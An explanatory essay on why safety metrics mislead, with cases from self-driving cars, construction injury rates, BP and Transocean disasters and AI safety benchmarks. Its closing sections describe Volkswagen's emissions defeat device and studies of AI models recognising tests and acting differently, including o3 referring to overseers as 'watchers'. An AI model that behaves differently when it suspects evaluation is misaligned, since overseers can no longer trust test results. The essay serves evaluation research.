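*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies similar reasoning to self-driving cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars' death rate is no higher, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

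That is the minimum, because it assumes the cars kill nobody. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a company would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating it, or 215 billion if they were only 5% safer.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objected to the assumption of a fleet of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400 years. Large fleets make the measurement possible, but the cars would share roads with the public long before anyone had the result, and a company would surely change the software many times in 14 years.

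California's permit rules require far fewer miles. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reports that manufacturers must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only rates above 6,000 crashes per 100 million miles, about 30 times the rate that human drivers report. The state also requires a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe, and nearly all the evidence about serious crashes has to come from that argument.

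More common events take less driving to measure. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show an injury rate as low as that of human drivers. For reported crashes, the figure was 1.6 million miles. Companies in many industries also track frequent, mostly minor events, because it would take too long to record enough deaths to measure. This works only if they record enough minor events and if these rise and fall with the serious ones.

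### Injury rates that move by chance

In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2020), Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues tested both conditions on the TRIR in construction. If each hour of work is a trial with a tiny chance of a recordable injury, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events.

A company whose 100 workers together work about 200,000 hours a year, and whose true TRIR is 1, has a 37% chance of no injuries in a year, a 37% chance of one, an 18% chance of two and an 8% chance of three or more. Its published TRIR would vary between 0, 1, 2 and 3 even if nothing on its sites changed. A client that hires only contractors with a published TRIR of 1.0 or below would reject this company after about one year in four.

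Hallowell and colleagues recommend publishing a range instead of a single number. One injury in 200,000 hours is a TRIR of 1.0, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 5.66. Even with many more hours worked, it can be unclear whether two companies' rates really differ. One company they invented has seven injuries in 980,000 hours (a TRIR of 1.4), and another has 24 in six million (0.8). If both had the same true rate, the first would still have at least seven of the 31 injuries about 13% of the time. To report a TRIR of 1.0 to within 0.05, a company would need about 300 million hours, which is a year's work for 150,000 people.

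They also examined 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They fitted statistical models to each company's record, tested how well the models predicted injury rates, and used simulations to estimate how much of the variation was random. The best model predicted the observed rate in only 2–4% of trials, so they concluded that the TRIR is 96–98% random. Reasonable predictions required at least 100 months of data.

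The report gives the total exposure as 3.26 trillion hours. That can't be right for ten companies, since it would take more than 100 million full-time workers over the 15 years. A total of 3.26 billion hours would be plausible, so the error may be only in the unit. The calculations for the invented companies don't depend on the total, but the error is a reason for another team to repeat the analysis.

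The figure of 96–98% describes how poorly a company's past rates predict its later ones over short periods. It does not mean that all workplaces are equally dangerous. Roofers get hurt more often than accountants, and enough data will show it. Hallowell and colleagues accept that the TRIR may be useful for comparing whole industries over long periods, but they object to using it to choose between contractors, reward managers or judge a new safety programme after a year.

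Trends in the TRIR were not statistically associated with deaths at the ten companies. This contradicts an old assumption that minor and fatal injuries occur in a fixed ratio and have the same causes, so that reducing one reduces the other. But deaths are much rarer than recordable injuries, so chance affects their number even more, and ten companies may not have had enough deaths to reveal a moderate link. Until somebody finds such a link in a larger dataset, a company has no good reason to treat a falling TRIR as evidence that its workers are less likely to die.

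### Faster repairs that may be luck

Averages can mislead in the same way as counts. Software companies often track *mean time to recovery*, the average time taken to restore a service after an incident, and credit any fall in it to a recent purchase or reorganisation. Davidovič used simulations to test whether the average can support such conclusions in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (Google, 2021).

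In the simulations, a change shortened incidents, yet the average often got worse. Blameless' *What are MTTx metrics good for*, an article from a software vendor, quotes results for three companies. The average got worse in 38% of simulations for Company A, 40% for Company B and 20% for Company C. Conference slides published by USENIX, a computing association, show that Company C had the most incidents, with 609 in 2019 against 173 at Company A and 103 at Company B. This is consistent with small samples causing the misleading averages.

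Luck can also make an average appear to improve. In a simplified example, suppose incidents last 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and a company compares 50 incidents before buying a new tool with 50 afterwards. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 60 × √(2/50), or 12 minutes. If the tool has no effect, the average will still fall by at least six minutes, or 10%, about 31% of the time. If the tool shortens incidents by 10%, the average will still rise about 30% of the time. Incidents at real companies can vary more than this, since a few very long ones may dominate the average.

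Davidovič concluded that such averages are poorly suited to making decisions or analysing trends. In *Measuring Incident Duration*, jabenninghoff draws on experience with cybersecurity incidents and says it would be a mistake to abandon these measurements entirely. He would rather work out how many incidents are needed to make them informative. In the simplified example, having an 80% chance of detecting the 10% improvement, with a 5% risk of a false positive, requires about 1,100 incidents before the change and as many after it. A large operator might collect that many over several years, but it would probably have changed many other things by then.

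### Miles that are not alike

Even a very long record can support a false comparison if the exposure differs. For years, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report *disengagements*, the times a car left autonomous mode because the driver took over or the system handed back control. People compared companies by disengagements per mile. But a test driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble adds a disengagement that might not have happened if the driver had waited to see whether the car coped. A company could therefore improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer, which would make its tests more dangerous.

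The choice of route can matter more than the quality of the software. Consider two invented companies.

| | Disengagements per 100,000 motorway miles | Disengagements per 100,000 city miles | Share of miles on motorways | Overall rate per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 2 | 20 | 90% | 3.8 |
| Company B | 1 | 15 | 10% | 13.6 |

Company B has a lower disengagement rate on both kinds of road, but its overall rate is more than three times Company A's because it drives mostly in cities. Analysts can correct for this by applying each company's rates to the same mix of roads. With half the miles on motorways and half in cities, Company A would have 11 disengagements per 100,000 miles and Company B would have 8. Company A could cut its uncorrected rate from 3.8 to 2.9 by moving from 90% to 95% motorway driving, with no change to its software. The correction works only if companies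 publish their miles by type of road. Differences in weather, time of day and traffic can distort the comparison in the same way.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles counted more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025. Its disengagement reports exclude simulations and cars operating under a deployment permit. A company that moved its easiest routes from testing to deployment would therefore report only on the harder ones, and its published disengagement rate could rise even as its cars improved.

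The California DMV proposed to replace disengagement reports with other measures. It updated its rules on April 28, 2026, in what California State Assembly (2026) calls the most significant change since 2018. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, from the DMV, lists new data on system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, as well as fuller collision reports and miles travelled. Hard braking probably happens often enough to give statistically stable rates, and it depends less on a test driver's judgement than disengagements do. But it is still a proxy for safety, and a company could lower the rate by making cars brake later or more gently, even when a child runs into the road.

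Another problem with comparisons to human drivers is that people don't report every crash. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in the United States, and an estimate of 382 including unreported ones. For injuries, the figures are 77 and 103. A self-driving company that logs every crash, however minor, should compare itself with the higher figures.

Between 2009 and 2015, Google's early test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, or 846 per 100 million miles. That is more than four times the rate of 190 reported for human drivers, but seven of the 11 crashes were too minor to require a report to the authorities. The other four give a rate of 308. Because there were so few crashes, the 95% interval runs from about 84 to 788, which includes the human rate. Kalra and Paddock cite a study by Blanco and colleagues which found that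 Google's cars might have fewer crashes with only property damage than human drivers, but could not draw conclusions about injuries or deaths.

Trained drivers sat behind the wheel in nearly all such tests, ready to intervene. The crash record therefore describes the car and driver together and omits crashes the driver prevented.

Insurance claims can provide a second source, because the person who files a claim wants compensation and has no stake in the company's safety record. Human-driven and self-driving cars both generate claims, so the same threshold can apply to both. But claims miss some crashes, because a driver may pay for a small dent to avoid a higher premium. Liability claims also depend on who was at fault as well as how often cars crash. Insurers have to compare drivers in the same places, since cars in crowded cities generate more claims than cars on empty country roads.

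### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

AI developers can test much faster than car companies, but the most popular models receive far more requests than any test set contains. OpenAI, for example, estimates how often its models misbehave by simulating production use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method loses resolution once events become rare enough. Developers can partly solve this by getting more information from each test than whether the model failed.

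In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with a particular unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a harmful request almost every time may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. Developers can estimate the elicitation probability by sampling many answers, or they can calculate the probability that the model assigns to one specific harmful answer without sampling it.

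The highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts tends to grow with the number of prompts, and Jones and colleagues found that it often does so in a regular way. They convert each probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then among the riskiest prompts

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The team fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extended it to estimate how risky the riskiest prompt in a much larger set would be.

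In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 100 million, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, one prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 1 in 100, and one in 100,000 at least 1 in 10. A developer who sent 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no failures, but could predict that the model would soon receive a prompt to which it often responds harmfully.

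The team tested this on older Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. The average absolute error was still below two percentage points because most of the probabilities were very small.

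The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

These tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, and many production systems receive far more requests than that. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further, but checking would take millions to billions of prompts. They also assumed that test prompts and production prompts come from the same source, but real attackers adapt their prompts to the model, and ordinary users find new uses for it.

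*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines test sets that lack a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request that it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion uses would include about 100. If these prompts differ from all the others, a forecast based on scores for ordinary prompts will miss them and be too low. On a collection of real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecasting method underestimated the highest risk for all 11 models tested. The behaviour measured was mild, as the team looked only at how likely each answer was to begin with an offensive word.

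Their remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and penalised the model for errors in the forecast. To discourage the model from becoming predictable by failing more often, they let the training lower risk scores but not directly raise them. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. The improvement may not extend to kinds of prompt missing from the training data, which are the kinds the original method misses.

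Developers can also estimate the rate of rare failures by making them more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, samples answers from that version, and then corrects for the difference in how likely each answer is from the two versions. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of an answer in the estimate for the original model. This technique, called *importance sampling*, can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling at that rate, a developer would see no harmful answers in 500 samples 95% of the time, and could then use the rule of three to exclude only rates above 0.6%.

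Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing severe failures could be dangerous, even in a test. The estimate can also be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces some of the original model's harmful answers, because 500 samples may then contain none of them.

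## Accurate metrics that count a different hazard

Even when staff notice and record every failure, nobody cheats, and the exposure is long enough to make the rate stable, a metric can mislead if people treat it as evidence about a different danger. For example, ten years without a burnt finger is some evidence of how a household's members handle hot pans, but not of whether the gas pipe behind the cooker is leaking.

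The oil industry distinguishes *personal safety* from *process safety*. Personal safety concerns falls, cuts and dropped objects, which are common and usually hurt one person. Process safety concerns fires, explosions and releases of dangerous material, which are rare and can kill many people at once. Two disasters involving BP show the danger of using personal safety figures to judge process safety.

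### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery in Texas restarted a tower that separates light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without drawing any off. At one point the liquid stood 158 feet high while the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and its vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some of which stood about 120 feet from the base of the stack.

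The refinery's main safety figure was its recordable injury rate. In July 2004 local managers told a visiting senior executive that the rate was the "best ever", and six days before the explosion the head of the site told supervisors that 2005 might be even better. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004. A recordable injury rate can fall even in a year with deaths because a death counts the same as a cut that needs stitches.

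The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) documents other figures that were getting worse. Incidents in which oil, gas or chemicals escaped from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The site aimed to complete 90% of its process-safety tasks on time, but the share fell from 95% to 79% over the same period. A manager traced that fall to 2003, when BP stopped counting the tasks towards bonuses. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose beyond the range of the level gauge in more than three quarters of the tower's startups, and operators did not report it.

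The federal investigators concluded that the very low injury rate had given BP a misleading picture of process safety. Their best evidence is that BP executives considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. Consultants who surveyed the workforce shortly before the disaster heard that managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophic accidents. A manager was judged on injuries straight away, but the consequences of neglected equipment might fall on a successor.

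The injury record may have been incomplete because, according to the site's own business plan, staff were not reporting every incident for fear of the consequences. But even a complete record would have missed the hazard, because the overfilled tower's earlier startups had injured no one and so added nothing to the injury rate.

An independent panel that BP set up after the explosion found "material deficiencies" in process safety at all five of its US refineries.

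### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

Five years later, on 20 April 2010, Transocean's drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was working for BP on the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 workers. Company executives were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on reportedly going seven years without a lost-time incident, which is an injury that keeps someone off work.

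The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists what BP had tracked in the Gulf in 2009. There were no deaths, no BP employees had missed work because of an injury, and the rate of such injuries among contractors was 0.1. BP also tracked some aspects of process safety by counting oil spills and gas releases, but it reported no numbers for overdue inspections or completed assessments of major accident risks, and its list had no entry for well kicks.

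A *kick* is an unplanned flow of oil or gas into a well. Crews can usually control a kick if they react quickly, but it can lead to a blowout. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012), the Deepwater Horizon crew had been slow to respond to a kick little more than a month before the disaster. Another Transocean crew had reacted late to a similar flow in the North Sea in December 2009, but the company did not effectively pass on the lessons to crews elsewhere. The injury rate could not measure these delays, because nobody is hurt when a crew controls a kick late but successfully. A record of how long each crew took to notice a kick would have measured part of what went wrong on the Deepwater Horizon.

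Transocean's figures show how little a catastrophe can affect an injury rate. Four of its workers had died in 2009 by October, but its TRIR was 0.85, just above its target of 0.82. In 2010, the year of the blowout, the TRIR was 0.74. For a company whose staff work 40 million hours a year, 11 deaths add 0.055 to the rate (11 × 200,000 ÷ 40,000,000), and preventing 12 sprained ankles would more than offset that increase.

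Transocean described 2010 as its best year in safety, and its bonus formula produced a safety payment of 115% of target. The board's committee cut the payment to 67.4% of target because of the deaths in that year's Deepwater Horizon explosion. After a public outcry, the executives gave their safety bonuses to the families of the dead.

About seven months before the blowout, Transocean's president told senior managers that he was "not convinced at all" that the company had the right leading indicators, meaning measures that warn of trouble before an accident. He complained that the existing ones only counted incidents in different ways and had nothing to do with preventing them. When investigators presented their early findings in 2012, Transocean told the Los Angeles Times it was gratified that they had recognised its commitment to personal safety, which nobody had disputed.

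The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists other accidents that followed good injury records, including explosions that killed 23 workers at a Phillips chemical plant in 1989 and seven at a Tesoro refinery in 2010. The Tesoro refinery had won a national safety award a few weeks earlier. These cases prove that a low injury rate cannot rule out a disaster, but not that the rate carries no information, because investigators chose them after something had exploded. If 90% of refineries have low injury rates, and those rates are unrelated to explosions, about 90% of explosions will happen at refineries with low rates. To find out whether there is any link, researchers would also have to include refineries that had no explosion.

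The US National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) gives a reason to expect only a weak link between everyday injuries and large accidents. Large accidents can have many causes that are mostly unrelated to those that programmes to prevent everyday injuries target. A handrail prevents falls but does not affect the pressure in a well. There is still some link, because a company's general attitude to safety can affect both, and a programme that prevents explosions also prevents the injuries they cause.

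### Green lights at Davis-Besse

Even indicators designed for the right kind of disaster are not always enough. In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, found a cavity the size of a football in the lid of the steel vessel that holds the fuel. Cooling water containing boric acid, which helps to control the reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly and depended on its emergency systems.

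The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rated plants on a set of performance indicators, each coloured green, white, yellow or red from best to worst. Davis-Besse's indicators were green. They tracked unplanned shutdowns, the availability of emergency equipment, leaks of cooling water and similar factors that bear on reactor accidents, but none measured the condition of the lid.

The leakage figures came closest to measuring the corrosion hazard, but the plant's unexplained leakage stayed well below the legal limit of one gallon a minute. That limit suits a pipe that is about to break, which may leak heavily first, but not corrosion, which a small leak can cause over years. A leak of a fifth of a gallon a minute releases nearly 300 gallons a day.

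Maintenance work provided better evidence. For years before the discovery, staff had to change the filters on radiation monitors inside the reactor building unusually often because boric acid and rust were clogging them. An NRC task force concluded in 2002 that the damage was preventable, and that the regulator, the plant's owner and the industry had all failed to follow up relevant experience. The indicators may have been correct about everything they covered, but judging the whole reactor safe because they were all green meant assuming that every important way for it to fail had an indicator.

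### Heinrich's triangle

Managers who judge the risk of disaster from minor injuries rely, often without knowing it, on an idea from the 1930s. Herbert Heinrich, who studied industrial accidents at an American insurance company, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that out of 330 accidents of the same kind, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers drew these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, published a similar triangle based on about 1.75 million accident reports.

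The triangle contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that minor accidents outnumber serious ones, which is true almost everywhere. The second is that they have the same causes, so preventing minor accidents also prevents serious ones. The first claim does not imply the second, as an invented factory shows.

| | Accidents a year | Chance that an accident is fatal | Expected deaths a year |
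|---|---|---|---|
| Trips and cuts | 300 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 |
| Gas leaks | 30 | 1 in 100 | 0.30 |
| Total | 330 | | 0.33 |

The factory launches a campaign that prevents 80% of trips and cuts. Total accidents fall from 330 to 90 (73%), but expected deaths fall only from 0.33 to 0.306 (7%). The ratio changes from one expected death per 1,000 accidents to one per 294. A manager who assumed this ratio was fixed would believe that the risk of death had fallen by almost three quarters.

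Fred Manuele, an American safety engineer, criticised Heinrich's evidence in articles from the 2000s onwards. Nobody has been able to check Heinrich's accident records, and he changed his description of them between editions. He also counted any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation office as a "major injury", so most of the injuries at the top of his triangle were far less serious than a death, let alone an explosion. Manuele also objected to applying the ratio to every kind of accident, since a worker who falls from high on a steel frame has not usually had hundreds of harmless falls first.

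Heinrich wrote about accidents of the same kind, but people applied his idea more broadly. His narrower claim has some support. In a 2004 study, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf compared the causes of near misses, damage and injuries on British railways. Only three of 21 types of cause differed significantly in how often they appeared at each level of severity. This does not prove that the causes are the same, especially given the modest sample, but it suggests that near misses on a railway can reveal a good deal about its accidents.

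By contrast, the injury rates of ten construction companies showed no statistical link with worker deaths, as described earlier.

### Airlines with more incidents and fewer deaths

Commercial aviation offers another test, because airlines report many non-fatal events and their flights are fairly similar. In a 2000 paper, the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang examined whether passengers were more likely to die on airlines with more of these events.

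They measured the danger as the probability that a passenger who picks one of an airline's flights at random will die on it. If the airline makes N flights and a share xᵢ of the passengers on flight i die, this probability is

Q = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

A crash that kills everyone adds 1 to the sum, and one that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2. Unlike a count of deaths, the measure therefore does not depend on how full the aircraft was.

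Among large US airlines in the first half of the 1990s, those with more non-fatal incidents and accidents tended to have a lower mortality risk. The pattern persisted when Barnett and Wang looked only at the more serious non-fatal events. Incident rates would not have helped a passenger choose the safest airline, and might have led to a worse choice than picking at random.

The data undermine the use of an overall incident rate to rank airlines by their risk of a fatal crash. Such a rate mixes turbulence injuries, scraped tails and engine trouble, which contribute to fatal crashes to very different degrees. The data don't show that incidents make flying safer. Fatal crashes were so rare that one more or one fewer could completely change an airline's position. With about ten airlines, a correlation has to be stronger than 0.63 in either direction for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and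 these correlations were weaker. Airlines that reported incidents more openly may also have had better safety departments, as in the hospital units where staff were more willing to discuss their mistakes.

### Close encounters over Washington

An incident count is more useful when the incident is an earlier stage of the disaster. On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. Until then, no US passenger airline had had a crash with dozens of deaths since February 2009. That record was accurate and covered a great many flights, but it combined every cause of a crash at every US airport, so it was little help in judging the risk on a particular helicopter route beside a runway.

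In March 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, published a count of earlier encounters between airliners and helicopters at the airport. Between October 2021 and December 2024 there were 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings. In 15,214 cases, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

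The larger number is a poor count of narrow escapes, because pilots who can see each other near a busy airport may legally fly less than a mile apart. The 85 cases, about one every two weeks, are more worrying. The investigators also found that a helicopter flying at the highest permitted altitude on the route could pass only about 75 feet below a jet landing on a particular runway. The safety board judged this separation insufficient and the risk intolerable. Its chair said that the aviation regulator could have recognised the problem from the same data at any time.

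By the rule of three, 39 months without a collision would alone rule out only rates above about one collision a year. The encounters gave a warning much sooner because they happened far more often than collisions and had the same cause, two streams of traffic crossing with too little space between them.

Hindsight makes such a measure look more obvious than it was. After any disaster, investigators can search through hundreds of statistics and find one that was rising beforehand. The choice of measure is more convincing if someone starts from a possible disaster and works backwards to the steps it requires. A mid-air collision requires two aircraft to come close, a blowout requires oil or gas to enter the well, and a tower overflow requires the tower to be overfilled. An organisation can identify and count these steps before anyone dies.

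### AI safety scores that track ability

Scores on tests of AI systems can also measure something other than the hazard they are named for. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers use safety benchmarks to show progress on problems such as false statements, bias and dangerous advice. Some of these tasks also require knowledge or reasoning, so a model may score higher because it has become more capable, even if nobody has worked on its safety.

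In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues statistically combined the scores of dozens of chat models on standard ability tests into a single capability score for each model. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score and with the amount of computation used to train the models. Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The models are now at least two generations out of date, so the individual correlations are of historical interest, but the method works for any group of models.

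The title *Safetywashing* refers to presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress in safety. A benchmark that closely tracks capability makes this easy, because any developer with a larger model can report a better safety score. *Safetywashing* acknowledges that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. A test that assigned scores at random would have a correlation of about zero.

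A benchmark that tracks capability can still measure a real gain in safety. If a more knowledgeable model recommends a dangerous drug dose in one of every 1,000 answers instead of four, patients who follow its advice are safer from that hazard, whatever caused the improvement. Texas City's falling injury rate may likewise have meant fewer injured workers. But the drop in dangerous doses does not show that the developer's safety research worked. It is also no evidence about dangers that grow with capability, such as the knowledge of poisons a model may gain as it learns more about medicine.

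Developers can separate progress in safety from progress in capability by comparing models of similar capability. Suppose models with a capability score of 60 typically score 70 on a safety benchmark, and models with a capability score of 80 typically score 85. A developer replaces a typical model from the first group with one that scores 80 on capability and 88 on safety. The safety score has risen by 18 points, of which 15 would be expected from greater capability alone. Safety work might explain the other three, if they are more than noise.

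### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

Correlation with ability is only one reason to doubt a safety score's *construct validity*, the degree to which a metric measures the property it is named after. A bathroom scale, for example, has good construct validity as a measure of weight but very little as a measure of health.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They coded each by hand for which risks it covered, how it turned results into a statement about risk, and how it connected its score to real-world harm.

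To assess coverage, the benchmarks were sorted by what people already knew about the risk. Of these, 170 tested for familiar problems with prepared triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 searched for new examples of problems that people expected but did not fully understand. Five tested for effects that are well documented in other research but usually left out of safety tests, such as a model's errors on unfamiliar kinds of data. Only two looked for problems nobody had anticipated. The Davis-Besse indicators had the same limitation, since they covered only the failures their designers had listed.

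Benchmark scoring also hides differences in severity. In 166 of the 210 benchmarks, the main or only result was the share of answers that passed or failed, so a rude remark and usable instructions for a weapon each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. In addition, 143 benchmarks relied on single exchanges, although people often talk to these systems at length.

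Yu and colleagues are cautious about their exact counts, which depend on human judgement. The review also shows less than its critical tone might suggest. Only 79 benchmarks had definitions or measures based on an established framework, regulation or social standard, but the others may still track real harm. Checking this would require comparing their predictions with what happens in use.

Their ten recommendations include stating which risks a benchmark leaves out, searching for unexpected failures, justifying severity scales, reporting uncertainty and recording the exact version of every model and prompt. They also propose weighting each failure rate by how often the situation arises:

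estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, which refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. With the shares Yu and colleagues took from a collection of real conversations, the formula gives about 11 unrefused queries per million for self-harm and 69 per million for hate. For violence and sexual content, the published inputs and results do not match, apparently because someone swapped two numbers. Whichever version is right, the most frequent of the four categories is at least 800 times as frequent as self-harm, although the refusal rates are all between 80% and 98%.

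The formula counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure, even if the answer is harmless, and it is valid only if a model responds to real requests as it does to test prompts. It also leaves out severity, even though a category with 11 dangerous answers per million could matter more than one with thousands of mildly offensive ones.

Yu and colleagues include severity in a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. In conversations about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, because the researchers assumed that about 20 times as many of these conversations took place with it. Its estimated harm per conversation was lower. These estimates also depend on an AI grader that agreed exactly with an expert on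 77% of 30 sampled answers.

A parent choosing between the two models needs the figure per conversation, while a health official needs the total to decide where a correction would help the most teenagers.

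## Systems that behave differently when tested

A test can count the right hazard, catch every failure and still mislead if the system behaves differently during the test. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold nearly half a million two-litre diesel cars in the United States with software that made them behave differently during emissions tests.

American regulators approved new cars based on a laboratory test, in which a car ran on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measured its exhaust. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog, and the limit for these was 0.07 grams per mile. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency sent Volkswagen in September 2015, software in some of the company's diesel cars tracked the car's speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the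 position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a roller test. When the readings matched the test procedure, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it made them less effective, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the limit.

The official figures correctly recorded what the cars emitted in the laboratory. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and measured their emissions on the road. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the laboratory test on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so ordinary driving conditions could not explain the difference.

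Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulators tested them again and still found high emissions. The company admitted what the software did only after the regulators refused to approve the next year's models, more than a year after the road tests. Repeating the standard laboratory test would not have revealed the problem, because the cars would have passed every time.

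Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to behave differently in emissions tests, but an AI model can come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. This can happen because training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a high score, and working out how a task is graded often helps a model earn one.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. Recognition alone does no harm, since a model could recognise every test and still act as it would anywhere else. cheema (2026) calls this consistency *evaluation invariance* in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. To judge whether a score is misleading, researchers have to find out how often a model recognises tests and what it does differently when it does.

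Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The simplest way to measure whether they suspect a test is to search this reasoning and count remarks such as "this looks like a test". The count misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down, and it can miss unusual wording. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026) describes how o3, one of the company's models, increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever might be checking its work. The researchers had to read a great deal of its reasoning by hand to spot this.

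In prompted classification, researchers show a model a conversation and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 openly available models this way on 500 conversations. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 50%. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance, and the best reached 71%. People scored 82% in an earlier study.

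Such a score shows what a model can recognise when asked, but the model may never consider the question during a task. It may also be relying on appearances, since tests often look like exam papers. Nayan and colleagues therefore tried a second set of prompts, in which some real requests were laid out like a benchmark and some test questions were worded casually. The best score fell to 62%. One model, Gemma 2 9B, dropped from 68% to 51%, so it had mostly been recognising the layout.

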